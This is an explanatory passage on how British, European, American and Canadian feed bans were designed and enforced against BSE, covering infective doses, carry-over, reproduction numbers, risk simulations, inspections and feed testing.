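When Britain introduced its first feed ban, many scientists and officials at the agriculture ministry assumed that infecting a calf would take much more than a gram. The BSE Inquiry traced this belief to experiments with scrapie. In mice, the scrapie agent was 50,000 to 100,000 times less effective when eaten than when injected into the brain, and one hamster study put the difference as high as a billion times. As early as December 1987, Raymond Bradley, who headed the BSE research programme at the Central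 Veterinary Laboratory, had proposed finding the minimum infective dose, but no project was designed to do so.

The officials were right that eating is an inefficient way to catch BSE. Konold and colleagues calculated that infecting a calf by mouth takes about 250,000 times as much of the agent as infecting it through the brain. But a gram of diseased cattle brain contains more than a million doses of the size that works by injection, so it is dangerous even to eat. Richard Kimberlin, the scrapie researcher who did the calculations for the first cattle experiment, later told the Inquiry that he had divided about a million injected doses per gram by 100,000. This implies that a tenth of a gram would infect half the calves that ate it, which is close to the final estimate. Yet before the experiment he had thought infection from one gram possible rather than probable.

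Earlier evidence had suggested that small doses could infect. In June 1988 scientists at the Neuropathogenesis Unit in Edinburgh began an experiment in which they fed half a gram of infected cattle brain to sheep and goats. By November 1990 they knew some of the sheep had fallen ill, although these might have had ordinary scrapie. In October 1991 they recorded disease in sheep from a scrapie-resistant line. The unit regularly sent data sheets to the ministry's laboratory, but the sheets left out the dose, so a reader who did not know the experiment's design could not tell how little brain the sheep had eaten.

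Ministry officials discussed the results of the cattle experiment with the feed trade in September 1994, six years after the ban began. By then animals in every group were falling ill, including those that had eaten one gram. This surprised some senior scientists, but not Wilesmith, who had believed from the outset that very small amounts of highly infectious tissue would be enough to infect cattle. In August 1995 the government ordered slaughterhouses to dispose of the whole skull, apart from the head meat, with the brain still inside. It didn't stop mills from putting mammalian MBM in pig and poultry feed until eight months later.

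The calf that had eaten one milligram did not show definite signs until about 2003. Britain had introduced its wider ban seven years earlier, so this result cannot have influenced that decision.

The Inquiry thought the old assumption might have led people to believe that occasional lapses in keeping cattle tissue out of feed were acceptable. This seems plausible. If a calf had needed to eat a whole brain to become infected, a little meal left in a mixer would have been harmless, and a ban that let mills keep handling MBM for pigs would have been sensible.

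### A worked example of carry-over

Suppose, for illustration, that a mill makes one tonne of pig feed containing 5 percent MBM. If 0.5 percent of the batch stays in the production line, five kilograms of pig feed, including 250 grams of MBM, enter the next batch of cattle feed. If that batch is also one tonne, MBM makes up one part in 4,000 of it.

The figure of half a percent is an assumption, but it is within the range risk analysts have used. *Harvard Risk Assessment of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy Update Phase IA* (Cohen and Gray, 2005) lists values of 0.1 and 1 percent for the share of banned material that passes into permitted feed each time contamination occurs.

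The 250 grams can infect a calf only if the MBM came from an infected animal. Most batches did not, so a mill could contaminate its cattle feed with MBM every day for months without harming an animal. When an infected cow did go into the meal, the risk could be considerable. In Cohen and Gray's simulation, an infected cow that dies on the farm and goes to a renderer carries on average about 8,000 times the dose that infects half the calves that eat it. If the renderer turned this cow and many healthy animals into one tonne of MBM, and cooking destroyed none of the agent, each 250 grams would contain two of those doses, equivalent to about 0.3 grams of brain.

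The number of infections then depends on how evenly the agent is spread. If 89 calves share the feed equally (Cohen and Gray's assumption for a typical batch), each eats the equivalent of about three milligrams of brain. In the feeding experiment, three of the 30 calves that ate either one or ten milligrams became infected. At that rate, the batch would infect about nine calves. But if all the agent were in one clump, only one calf would eat it, so the batch could infect at most one.

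British farms looked more like the second case. Calves of the same age on a farm ate feed from the same deliveries, but usually only a few became ill, and geneticists found no difference between the affected animals and the others. Wilesmith and the government's scientific advisers therefore proposed that the agent came in "packets", small pieces of highly infectious material that one animal might eat.

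The BSE Inquiry doubted this because renderers and feed manufacturers had testified that they ground MBM into particles of less than three millimetres and mixed each batch thoroughly. It suggested investigating other explanations, such as sores in the mouth or gut that might let the agent into some calves more easily. However, fine grinding would not make every dose equal. A particle three millimetres across weighs more than ten milligrams, so one from an infected brain could still carry enough of the agent to infect a calf, even after cooking had destroyed part of it. Nobody could check for packets directly, because no test could detect the agent in feed.

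### How much a ban has to block

The reproduction number is the average number of new infections caused by one infected animal, and an epidemic shrinks when this number is below one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that without a ban each infected cow leads to four more. A ban that blocks 90 percent of this transmission reduces the number to 0.4, so the epidemic shrinks, but a ban that blocks 70 percent reduces it only to 1.2, so the epidemic still grows, but more slowly. In general, if the reproduction number without a ban is *R*, the ban has to block more than 1 − 1/*R* of transmission, which is 75 percent in this example.

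An epidemic can decline for decades under such a ban while new animals continue to become infected. If 1,000 cattle are infected when the ban starts and the reproduction number falls to 0.4, they infect 400 others, which infect 160, which infect 64, and so on, for a total of about 670 new infections. For BSE, each step takes around five years because most of the agent that reaches the feed comes from animals near the end of their incubation period. After 35 years there would still be one or two new infections. A reproduction number of 1.2 would instead give 1,200 infections in the first step and 1,440 in the next.

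Because BSE incubates for so long, counting sick cattle would not reveal a difference between the two bans for the first few years. In the United Kingdom, annual confirmed cases rose from 446 in 1987 to 37,280 in 1992, even though the ban began in 1988.

### Estimates for Britain

The real reproduction number before the ban was probably much higher than four. *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* cites an estimate by the epidemiologist de Koeijer that one infected cow could infect 15 to 20 others through rendering and feed. If so, a ban had to block about 93 to 95 percent of transmission for the epidemic to shrink.

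The counts of British cases by year of birth give a rough idea of how far the number fell. A calf infected in 1987 would typically have become ill around 1992, and its remains could then have infected calves born that year. There were 36,876 known cases among cattle born in 1987 and 3,201 among those born in 1992, or 0.09 later cases for each earlier one. The same comparison between cattle born in 1989 and 1994 gives 0.11.

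These ratios are not true reproduction numbers, because incubation periods vary and many cases have no recorded birth year. They also reflect Britain's other measures in those years, including destroying sick cattle. But they are so far below one that better records would probably not change the conclusion. Compared with de Koeijer's estimate, they suggest that transmission fell by about 99 percent. If each infection had still led to 15 more, cattle born in 1992 would have produced over half a million cases by the same calculation. The 1988 ban could therefore have blocked nearly all transmission even though there were tens of thousands of cases in cattle born after it.

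Ricci and colleagues note that the decline was still slower than scientists had expected. If the ban had been perfect, no calf would have caught BSE from new feed after 1988, and the epidemic would have ended as the cattle infected earlier died.

The large fall in infections is also some evidence that the agent reached cattle in packets. Suppose that after the ban half a percent of the agent still reached cattle. If it came in packets that each infected one calf and missed the others, infections would also fall to half a percent of their former number, and a reproduction number of 15 would become 0.075. If every calf ate one two-hundredth of its previous dose, the curve from the feeding experiment suggests that infections would fall only about tenfold, and the reproduction number would stay above one. The curve is least reliable at such low doses, and the leak may have been much smaller than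 half a percent. Still, such a large fall is easier to explain if most calves ate none of the agent.

### The simulation of an American outbreak

The United States had almost no BSE cases from which to estimate a reproduction number, so its agriculture department relied on a simulation developed by a team from Harvard and Tuskegee University. *Evaluation of the Potential for Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy in the United States* (Cohen, Duggar and colleagues, 2001) described the first version. Each run started with a number of infected cattle entering the country and tracked the agent from those animals through slaughterhouses, renderers, feed mills and farms for 20 simulated years. The team repeated each run many times because whether a particular infected carcass ends up in cattle feed depends on chance.

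According to the Harvard Gazette (2001), the team assumed in every scenario that compliance with the feed ban would be incomplete, even after the discovery of a first case.

For the 2005 update, Cohen and Gray based most of their compliance figures on government inspections of firms that handled banned protein. They gave renderers a 1.8 percent chance of contaminating permitted meal with banned material, and feed mills a 1.9 percent chance of contaminating permitted feed. The chance of labeling a banned product as permitted was 2.3 percent for renderers and 4 percent for mills. They also assumed that farmers gave 1 to 2 percent of the feed containing banned protein to cattle, by mistake or on purpose, which they called misfeeding.

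With these assumptions, ten infected imports led to an average of 3.5 new cases over 20 years. Cohen and Gray then repeated the exercise with 500 imports. They considered so many very unlikely, but the larger number gave more precise averages for less computing time. The outcome was an average of 180 new cases and a reproduction number of 0.24, so the disease would have died out. They next changed one assumption or rule at a time:

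| Change | Average new cases in 20 years |
|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| Contamination at 14–16 percent and mislabelling at 5 percent | 200 |
| Separate production lines for banned and permitted material | 180 |
| Misfeeding at 15 percent | 2,600 |
| Incubation period twice as long | 43 |
| No MBM of any kind in cattle feed | 170 |
| Highest-risk tissues of cattle over 12 months kept out of all feed, with perfect compliance | 35 |

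Misfeeding mattered far more than contamination at the mill. With 15 percent misfeeding, the average reproduction number was 0.89, but in the worst 5 percent of runs it was 1.0 or higher, which means BSE could have persisted or slowly spread. If a mill has a 1.9 percent chance of contaminating its cattle feed, and each event transfers 1 percent of the banned material, then about 0.02 percent of that material reaches cattle through contamination. Misfeeding of 1 to 2 percent delivers 50 to 100 times as much. Removing the most infectious tissues works well in the simulation because it makes the feed less dangerous however it reaches cattle.

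This seems to contradict the evidence from Britain and France, where investigators concluded that cross-contamination was a main source of infection. Much of the difference may come from the 1.9 percent figure, which Cohen and Gray took from the share of mills that inspectors had cited for inadequate safeguards against mixing. That share does not measure how often contamination happens, because a mill can follow an approved clean-out procedure and still leave some meal in the line. If it does so every time it switches from pig feed to cattle feed, the chance of contamination at each changeover is 100 percent.

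Cohen and Gray had even less information about misfeeding, the assumption that mattered most. They wrote that no new evidence had appeared in three years, and they kept 15 percent as their worst case. The simulation can show the effects of a given rate of misfeeding, but nobody knew the actual rate on American farms. The original report also simulated Switzerland, which had a real outbreak, but even a good match there would not show what American farmers fed their cattle.

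Experts disagreed about how far to trust the results. After an infected cow was found in Washington State in 2003, the agriculture secretary consulted a panel of international specialists, who called for stronger measures. An FDA spokeswoman called the difference between their conclusions and Harvard's "striking", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Experts Disagree Over Mad Cow Risk*. George Gray considered the panel too pessimistic, and the Utah news outlet KSL reported that he thought its members had misunderstood the method. William Hueston, a panel member, told KSL that the two reports said much the same thing, but he still wanted more testing and a broader feed ban. These positions are closer than they sound, because a reproduction number below one means that an outbreak should end, but the government might still want to prevent the infections that would occur first.

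R-CALF USA, an association of cattle producers, objected that the 2005 update examined violations of the feed ban but ignored weaknesses in the ban itself. FSIS, the agriculture department's food safety agency, published the comment with its response. The distinction matters because even full compliance with the American rule would not have kept cattle protein out of cattle feed. Among its many exemptions, the rule let farmers feed their cattle plate waste and poultry litter.

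### The exponential decline in Europe

Ricci and colleagues used a simpler method in their opinion for EFSA. They fitted an exponential curve, in which the number of cases falls by the same percentage every year, to cases in European cattle born after the bans. The fit was consistent with a single EU-wide epidemic declining to zero.

Annual cases in the EU fell by about 34 percent a year, according to one estimate. At that rate, 1,000 annual cases would fall to 16 after ten years. Over five years, roughly one cycle of infection, annual cases would fall to about an eighth of their initial number. This is close to the British ratios of 0.09 and 0.11, although the EU introduced stricter bans during the decline and the two calculations use different data.

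An exponential curve describes how fast cases fell but contains no information about feed. It would fit equally well whether mills gradually reduced carry-over, farmers slowly used up old stocks, or a series of bans each removed part of the remaining contamination. It also depends on how many cattle each country tested, since less testing can look like a decline in disease. Because the curve approaches zero without reaching it, we should expect a few isolated cases many years later. The curve cannot show whether a particular late case, such as the one in Ayrshire in 2024, belongs to the end of the old epidemic or has a new source.

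## How the bans were enforced: inspections, audits and feed tests

The American simulation took most of its compliance figures from government inspections, but "compliance" with a feed ban can mean three things. A firm may follow the required procedures, such as labelling its products and cleaning its equipment. Its cattle feed may contain no banned protein. Or the feed may be free of the BSE agent, which is what protects the cattle. Inspectors could check procedures fairly easily. They could look for banned protein only once they had a suitable test, and they had no practical way to look for the agent.

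### A ban without a test

When Britain's ban took effect in July 1988, no laboratory could detect ruminant protein in compound feed. The BSE Inquiry found that the local authorities enforcing the ban had no guidance on how to do so, and that officials had no power to take random samples. Officials could still read a mill's recipes and invoices, which might expose a firm that was knowingly putting the banned ingredient in cattle feed, but would not reveal carry-over from other feed made at the same mill.

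Microscopes could reveal bone fragments in feed, but a fragment did not prove an offence, because British mills could lawfully put pig meal in cattle feed until 1994 and poultry meal until the end of 2000. Irish officials also had ambiguous results. According to Farmers Weekly's *Irish tests find meat in feed* (1997), their test had found bone from either birds or mammals in 76 feed samples since the start of 1996. Irish officials were still investigating 39 of these cases in February 1997, while farmers accused the minister and the feed industry of a major failure.

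### The ELISA test

British government scientists therefore tried to develop a test for the protein itself. They used an ELISA (enzyme-linked immunosorbent assay), in which antibodies bind to a chosen protein and an enzyme makes the binding visible, usually as a colour change. They could draw on earlier work on identifying which species a piece of meat came from.

Compound feed was much harder to test than meat. As a minister explained in Hansard (1996), many of the plant ingredients interfered with the test or reacted with it as if they were animal protein, so feed that contained no animal protein could test positive. The scientists found ways to purify the samples, and in June 1994 they began trying the test on feed from farms. Some of this feed contained ingredients they had not tested before, which caused new false positives. The ministry did not consider the test secure enough to use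 at feed mills until mid-1995.

False positives were a serious problem because a positive result could be evidence of a crime. The BSE Inquiry recorded that the feed trade feared prosecution, which was reasonable when a harmless plant ingredient could cause a positive result. False positives would also have made the test a poor basis for a prosecution.

During the trials, the government's laboratory analysed 1,577 samples between June 1994 and January 1996, or about 80 a month, according to a Scottish Office answer in Hansard (1996). Vets collected feed from farms they visited because of a suspected BSE case, according to a list of control measures in Hansard (1996). These samples could show whether banned protein was still reaching farms, but not what had infected the sick cow, which had probably eaten the contaminated feed about five years earlier.

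Local authorities could not run the test. The ministry had trouble validating it and had only limited stocks of the antisera (the serums that contain the antibodies), so it equipped just one of its laboratories to run it. Other bodies could send samples there if that laboratory had spare capacity. The ministry also tried commercial kits, but their sensitivity varied too much for legal use.

Random sampling at feed mills began in February 1996, seven and a half years after the ban took effect and two months before Britain's wider ban. So for nearly the whole period in which mills could lawfully use the meal in pig and poultry feed, nobody routinely tested the cattle feed they made on the same lines. A minister acknowledged that by June 1996 the government had not prosecuted any feed producer for breaking the BSE rules on cattle feed (Hansard, 1996). Where officials found problems, they had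 worked with the producer to fix them. Some firms had broken the ban deliberately, so the lack of prosecutions is not evidence that violations were rare.

The first results from the new programme were encouraging. According to another answer in Hansard (1996), laboratories tested 928 samples in February and March and found sheep or pig protein in eight and cattle protein in none. Even if the test never missed cattle protein, the share of feed containing it could still have been as high as about one in 300 (at 95 percent confidence, given 928 random samples). Four more samples tested positive in April, after an incident at a poultry mill, but none contained cattle protein.

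By June 1997 the programme had tested more than 9,000 samples, and fewer than 2 percent were positive or inconclusive, according to Hansard (1997). The investigations completed by then had found no mammalian protein in ruminant feed. The minister did not say how investigators had cleared the suspicious samples, or how this finding fitted with the sheep and pig protein reported a year earlier. Some of those results may have been false positives.

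The birth-year counts show that most of the fall in new infections happened before this testing began. Many mills and farmers must have changed what they fed to cattle even though no test could have caught them if they hadn't, and a 1990 ban on using the riskiest cattle offal in any animal feed made the remaining contamination less dangerous. Testing may have helped to keep mills careful afterwards.

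### American inspections

The FDA's 1997 rule specified the labels, records and cleaning procedures that firms needed, so American inspectors had definite requirements to check. But for several years the FDA could not say how many firms were complying. In a January 2002 report, GAO called the agency's inspection data "severely flawed". The FDA had not yet identified and inspected all the firms the rule covered. It had left some firms for two years or more after a failed inspection before inspecting them again, and had taken no enforcement action against others that had failed several times. The FDA agreed with GAO's recommendations.

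GAO found improvements when it returned to the subject in February 2005. The FDA had trained federal and state inspectors to use a common method and form, and it recorded the results more promptly in a better data system. It had also begun to set priorities by risk, placing about 570 firms that processed banned protein in the highest group. State inspectors carried out about 70 percent of the inspections. GAO based its assessment on 404 randomly selected inspection reports, a survey of 38 states, and 19 inspections that its auditors observed.

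The FDA's inspections still left large gaps in coverage. Inspectors had visited about 14,800 firms since 1997. The FDA acknowledged that the rule covered more firms, but the agency had no uniform way to find them. Some inspectors recorded the names of a firm's suppliers and customers, which the FDA could have compared with its own list, but its guidance did not ask inspectors to record those names.

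About 2,800 of the known firms, or 19 percent, were last inspected in 1999 or earlier. Roughly two-thirds of these were farms that fed cattle and no other animals, and the FDA thought such farms were unlikely to change. Visiting them less often seems sensible, since a farm without pigs or chickens has no pig or poultry feed to give its cattle by mistake. But about 400 of the 2,800 were feed mills. A mill that used no banned protein in 1999 could have started using it later without having to tell the FDA, and the FDA would have kept treating it as low-risk.

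Inspectors also paid little attention to trucks. Among the inspection reports that GAO examined, 82 concerned firms that handled cattle feed and also processed banned protein. Inspectors had documented procedures for cleaning vehicles at only 11 of these firms, partly because the inspection form had no specific question about it. The FDA had no record of whether the other 71 firms cleaned their trucks adequately.

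Despite these gaps, the FDA reported that 99 percent of the industry was complying. It based the figure on about 570 firms, fewer than 4 percent of those that inspectors had visited. Concentrating on firms that processed banned protein was reasonable, because they had the most opportunity to contaminate cattle feed. But the result could not support a claim about the whole industry, and it excluded firms that inspectors had never found. It also mainly measured whether firms followed procedures. Inspectors checked equipment and documents but did not routinely sample feed, so a mill could pass despite carry-over.

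During one inspection that GAO's auditors attended, the inspector discovered that a firm's process had been letting banned protein into cattle feed for nearly a year. The firm voluntarily recalled the feed. The FDA considered this sufficient and did not tell the state or the US agriculture department, whose officials said they would have traced the cattle and tested them for BSE at slaughter.

The FDA had never sent such a warning, although its own procedures called for one. It argued that none was needed because nobody had found BSE in a cow born in the United States. Four months after GAO's report, a 12-year-old cow became the first such case. The case was atypical, so it is not evidence that violations of the ban had infected cattle. But the FDA could no longer cite the absence of cases in US-born cattle as a reason not to warn the other authorities.

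GAO also objected that feed for export did not have to carry the label warning against feeding it to cattle. Somebody could divert the unlabelled feed back to American cattle, or foreign farmers could give it to theirs. The FDA replied that it could not require the label without a change in the law. It called GAO's study thorough but disagreed with four of its nine recommendations.

### The American dispute over feed tests

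The FDA did not make feed tests a routine part of inspections because the available tests could not distinguish banned meat and bone meal from exempt products such as cattle blood and milk protein. A positive result might come from legal feed. GAO had described the same limitation in 2002, and had added that rendering damages or destroys the genetic material, bone and protein that the tests detect, so a test might also miss banned protein.

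Many state officials nevertheless found testing useful. Of the 38 states that inspected firms for the FDA, 18 took feed samples to look for animal material. Their officials told GAO that a positive result was informative if the firm claimed not to use exempt products. They also thought tests could show whether a firm had cleaned its equipment and vehicles adequately. These are good answers to the FDA's objection, which applies only where exempt products may be present. The FDA had also created much of the ambiguity itself by exempting those products.

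The FDA started a small testing programme in August 2003, separate from its inspections. Analysts looked at feed under a microscope for bone, hair and muscle fibre, and a second analyst checked anything suspicious. Some samples also went through PCR (polymerase chain reaction), a method that copies DNA until there is enough to identify the kind of animal it came from. GAO gave the results for 989 samples in a letter to senators in October 2005.

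| Feed sampled | Samples | Potential violations | Confirmed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for cattle | 662 | 141 | 1 |
| Usable for cattle or other animals | 242 | 44 | 0 |
| Intended for other animals | 85 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 989 | 215 | 1 |

Laboratories flagged more than a fifth of the samples, but the FDA's district offices confirmed only one violation. Nearly all the others may have contained exempt products, as the FDA's argument would suggest, or the offices may have missed some violations. GAO could not tell, because the FDA had not required its offices to record what they had checked or why they had cleared a sample. When GAO asked for this information, most offices had to reconstruct it months later.

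The reconstructed accounts were not very reassuring. There had been no inspection or other regulatory follow-up for 82 of the 215 suspicious samples, and offices had made a special visit or investigation for only 13. They had cleared 77 samples by comparing the laboratory result with earlier inspection records, and another 74 by reading the list of ingredients. There was one confirmed violation, but the final count may have been higher because 12 samples were still under review and the offices listed another 8 as possible mislabelling or adulteration.

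An earlier inspection might explain a suspicious sample if the inspector had recorded exactly which animal products the firm was using when it made the feed. Otherwise, the office was dismissing a test result based on the paperwork the test was supposed to check. In such cases, GAO wanted dated invoices or a new inspection.

The one confirmed violation shows that an ingredient list can mislead. Analysts found cattle hair in cattle feed whose label listed poultry meal, a legal ingredient. The district office traced the meal to a renderer that had previously processed banned material and had not cleaned its equipment adequately. The mill may have honestly listed what it thought it had bought, and an inspector who read only the mill's documents might have found nothing wrong.

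The programme was also too slow to keep much contaminated feed away from cattle. For 473 of the 989 samples, more than 30 days passed between collection and the laboratory's report, and for 21, more than 100 days. The FDA and the industry agreed that cattle eat feed soon after it is made, so the feed might already have been eaten when a late result arrived. Investigators could still use the result to find a careless supplier.

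Laboratories and offices applied the instructions inconsistently. They recorded 29 samples as compliant even though analysts had found mammalian protein from an unidentifiable source. Labels or ingredient lists were missing for 28 of the suspicious samples. Managers at headquarters received a weekly spreadsheet, but each version overwrote the last, so they could not compare results over time.

The FDA objected that GAO had devoted a whole report to one small part of its work. It worried that foreign buyers of American beef would read the title as a judgement on all the country's BSE controls, and GAO changed the title. The FDA denied that it had supervised the programme badly, but its officials agreed that the delays were unacceptable. In June 2005, before the letter came out, the FDA told district offices to complete their reviews within 30 working days and record them. From July, laboratories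 had to use PCR to check samples that seemed to contain mammalian bone or hair. PCR would help to distinguish cattle material from pig material, but not banned cattle meal from cattle blood, which contains the same DNA.

### European audits and the limits of sampling

After the European Union banned nearly all processed animal protein from farm feed in 2001, the European Commission's Food and Veterinary Office audited each country's enforcement. In their 2017 opinion, Ricci and colleagues reviewed the audits of the eleven countries that had found BSE in cattle born after that ban. Besides the contaminated material mentioned earlier, the auditors found shortcomings in enforcement in the early years, which the countries gradually corrected.

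Ricci and colleagues concluded that feed tests had limited power to find low levels of contamination. The tests themselves were very sensitive, but inspectors could sample only a tiny part of the feed.

Hill, Horigan and colleagues report in *A review of feed controls to prevent BSE* that Britain's National Feed Audit took 17,280 samples in 2004, its peak year, and has taken about 5,300 a year since 2011. About 94 percent of samples come from farms, feed mills and feed mixers. The farms sampled are mostly those that keep both ruminants and other animals, because the risk of cross-contamination is highest there.

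Suppose, for illustration, that one batch of feed in 10,000 contains banned protein. If inspectors sample *n* batches at random, and a sample from a contaminated batch has a probability *s* of testing positive, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*/10,000)^*n*.

If every sample from a contaminated batch tests positive (*s* = 1), testing 17,280 samples gives an 82 percent chance of finding at least one such batch, and testing 5,300 gives a 41 percent chance. But if the protein is in clumps, the inspector's scoop may miss it. If only one sample in ten from a contaminated batch contains a clump, the chances fall to 16 and 5 percent. A year without a positive result would then be weak evidence that there was no such contamination. The real programme should do somewhat better because it concentrates on risky farms.

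Hill and colleagues, who work for the British animal health agency, found that the probability of detecting a contaminant had neither risen nor fallen over time, and that detections were isolated incidents. They concluded that the smaller programme is no worse at finding contaminated samples. This may be true of each sample, but if the rate stays the same, a programme with less than a third as many samples will find less than a third as many incidents.

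They also write that the BSE Inquiry counted feed testing among the measures that had a "dramatic cumulative effect" on infections. In the Inquiry's report, those words describe the bans themselves. That fits the timing better, because infections had already fallen a long way before random testing began.

More sensitive tests also produce more false alarms. *Updated quantitative risk assessment (QRA) of the BSE risk* (Ricci, Allende and colleagues, 2018) examined a European version of the problem the FDA had described. Feed manufacturers may lawfully use small amounts of dairy products, for example to carry additives, and PCR detects the cattle DNA in them. EU officials expected more of these false alarms if they allowed pig protein in poultry feed and poultry protein in pig feed, because laboratories would then need to rely more on PCR to look for ruminant material. They considered treating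 any result below a fixed number of DNA copies as negative, which they called a "technical zero".

Ricci and colleagues estimated how much contamination would be missed if the cut-off were raised from the existing 10 copies. Raising it to 100 would reduce the detection of feed containing ruminant material by about 47 percent, and raising it to 300 would reduce it by about 79 percent. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 20 to 77 percent for the 100-copy cut-off. Lawful dairy products also count as ruminant material in these estimates, so not all the missed feed would be illegal. But at a cut-off of 100 copies or more, at least half of the feed containing ruminant material would go undetected.

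The effect would be worse if the new rules also increased contamination. Laboratories were finding ruminant DNA in 0.5 percent of farm samples, 0.65 percent of other feed samples and 1.9 percent of border samples. If the true rate rose to 5 percent everywhere and the cut-off rose to 300 copies, the share of all feed that was contaminated but undetected would increase nearly fourfold.

Ricci and colleagues suggested testing the animal protein before a manufacturer mixes it into feed. The protein has not yet been combined with lawful dairy ingredients, so a positive result is much easier to interpret and testers don't need to ignore small amounts of DNA. They also recommended keeping the ingredients of ruminant feed physically separate from those of other feed.

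### Banned protein and the BSE agent

None of these tests was designed to detect the BSE agent. When a British MP asked in 1996 how many feed samples had been contaminated with it, the minister replied that nobody had tried to find out. She said that the presence of mammalian protein would breach the rules but was "not synonymous with infection". The only available test for the agent was a bioassay, in which scientists expose laboratory animals to the material and wait to see whether they become ill. She said this was so insensitive that it would almost certainly detect nothing in feed.

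In their 2018 assessment, Ricci and colleagues defined contamination as the presence of any ruminant material in feed, lawful or not, and whether or not it carried the BSE agent. They defined exposure as cattle having access to such feed, and stressed that neither contamination nor exposure was directly associated with infectivity.

By then, a small amount of cattle protein in European feed was much less dangerous than it would have been in Britain in 1988, because few European cattle had BSE and slaughterhouses were removing the most infectious tissues. Ricci and colleagues estimated that all the BSE infectivity reaching EU cattle through contaminated feed in a year was 5% of the dose that would infect half the animals that ate it. Even at the upper end of their range, they expected this to cause fewer than one new infection a year.

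The estimate assumed that 0.1 percent of ruminant feed was protein from other animals, and that up to 5 percent of that protein actually came from ruminants. The low risk depended on the other controls as well as the feed ban. With the same contamination, the model gave up to four new cases for each infected cow, enough to sustain an epidemic, if slaughterhouses left the dangerous tissues in the infected carcass and rendering destroyed none of the agent.

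Full compliance does not guarantee that cattle will stay free of infection. The British case of 2018 was in a cow in Aberdeenshire. APHA (2019) investigated the cow and its birth herd and found no evidence that anyone had broken the BSE controls at any point, but it could not establish that the cow's feed had been free of the BSE agent.

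## What changed when the bans were tightened

Contamination continued under the first bans because mills could still legally put cattle protein in pig and poultry feed. Governments could either enforce the ruminant ban better or adopt one of three stricter designs.

| Design | Where it applied | How the agent could still reach cattle |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the material in ruminant feed only | Britain from 1988, Canada and the United States from 1997 | Pig or poultry feed left in a mill or truck, or given to cattle on the farm |
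| Remove the most infectious tissues from all feed | Britain from 1990, Canada from 2007, United States from 2009 | The same routes, but with much less of the agent |
| Require separate equipment or plants | Optional in the United States from 1997, a condition of the EU's relaxation in 2021 | Mistakes on the farm, or mixing before the material reaches the mill |
| Ban the material in feed for all farmed animals | United Kingdom from 1996, European Union from 2001 | Old stocks, contaminated imports and illegal use |

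Countries tightened their bans at different times and in different ways, which allows a rough comparison. But infections were already falling when most of these rules took effect, so a further fall is not enough to show that a rule worked.

### The British offal ban of 1990

In November 1989 Britain banned the cattle organs most likely to carry BSE, including the brain and spinal cord, from human food. Renderers could still turn them into meal for pigs and poultry. In July 1990 a minister told Parliament that no evidence supported banning the organs from pig and poultry feed (Hansard, 1990). Two months later the government banned them from all animal feed, because a pig had fallen ill after scientists injected it with infected cattle brain.

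The government meant the offal ban to protect pigs, poultry and pets, and assumed that the 1988 ban already protected cattle. But cattle probably benefited most, because calves were still eating traces of pig and poultry feed, and no farmed pig or chicken is known to have caught BSE. Mills could still contaminate cattle feed with meal left in the mixer, but the contamination was less dangerous because that meal should no longer have contained brain or spinal cord.

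In June 1991 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, said that the banned offal yielded 25,000 to 30,000 tonnes of protein a year, out of about 400,000 tonnes that renderers produced, according to Hansard's *bovine offal*. The offal ban therefore removed 6 to 8 percent of the meal and, if slaughterhouses removed the organs properly, around nine-tenths of the infectivity.

Removing nine-tenths of the BSE agent would have prevented about nine-tenths of infections if the agent came in packets that each infected one calf, but only about two-thirds if many calves each ate a little of it.

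The British birth-year counts do not show a sudden improvement after the offal ban. Known cases fell by more than half between cattle born in 1989 and those born in 1990, but most of the 1990 calves were born before the ban. Cattle born in 1991 had only about a fifth fewer cases than those born in 1990. However, the number of cattle falling ill was still rising steeply and did not peak until 1992, so renderers were probably receiving more infected animals each year, many of which still looked healthy. Without the offal ban, infections might well have risen again.

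The ban also depended on slaughterhouses separating the right organs. Until August 1995 they were allowed to remove the brain from the skull, which risked leaving infectious tissue in a head that then went to an ordinary renderer. Mills could not check for this, because no test could distinguish meal containing brain from meal without it.

### Bans covering all farmed animals

Britain banned mammalian MBM from all farm feed in April 1996, two weeks after the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new human disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD). Feed mills then had no reason to keep MBM, which removed the source of carry-over. The rule also became easier to enforce, because any MBM found at a mill, which under the old ban was probably there for pig feed, was now evidence of an offence.

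A rough calculation suggests that infections fell faster than they would have without the tighter bans. Known cases fell by 45 percent between British cattle born in 1993 and those born in 1994, the steepest drop between consecutive birth years since 1990. If cases had kept falling at that rate, cattle born after July 1996 would have had about 670. They have had 180, even though Britain searched much harder for infected animals in those years.

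The ban does not account for all of the difference. From the spring of 1996, Britain also kept nearly all cattle over 30 months old, the animals most likely to have the agent in their brains, out of both food and feed. If a mill had illegally kept using British MBM, the meal would have been much less infectious than before. The stricter slaughterhouse rules of 1995 would also have helped.

The effect of the EU's 2001 ban is even harder to evaluate. Sixty cases in cattle born after the ban is few for a continent, but the EU had also required its members to remove the riskiest tissues at slaughter since October 2000, and it greatly expanded testing in 2001. More testing finds more cases, which would hide part of any improvement. The decline in European cases fits an exponential curve, with no obvious break that could be attributed to the total ban.

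A total ban was a sensible response to the failures that inspectors had found in several countries, even though nobody can calculate how many infections it prevented.

### Canada's rule of 2007

Canada kept its 1997 ban on most mammalian protein in ruminant feed and announced in June 2006 that it would also remove the most infectious tissues (specified risk material) from all animal feed, pet food and fertiliser. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Canada's Enhanced Feed Ban* (2006) estimated that this would keep more than 99 percent of any potential infectivity out of the feed system. After the rule took effect in July 2007, officials told a House of Commons committee that Canada should now eradicate BSE within ten years instead of several decades.

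The forecast has held up fairly well. Canada's last classical case was in 2015, in a cow born in 2009, according to the Canada Gazette. The cow was born almost two years after the stricter rule took effect, so the rule did not end transmission at once. No later case was known as of July 2026.

This is encouraging evidence for tissue removal, though Canada had so few cases that chance could have affected the date of the last one. The 1997 ban was also still in force, and the same government document credits it with greatly reducing BSE and eventually ending the epidemic. If each infected animal was already causing fewer than one new infection, the disease would have died out without the 2007 rule. The rule would then have only sped this up, and officials had promised only that it would do so.

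Trade was another motive. When the rule took effect, the Government of Canada said the change would help producers regain access to foreign markets and support the country's international BSE status. A government might therefore adopt a stricter ban to reassure foreign buyers, even if it expects the ban to prevent few additional infections.

### Why the United States did not require separate lines

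The FDA received more than 840 comments on its proposal to remove brains and spinal cords from all feed. Several recommended requiring dedicated facilities and equipment, so that banned protein left in a mill's production line could not contaminate cattle feed made there later. Another comment objected that this requirement would force some renderers to close.

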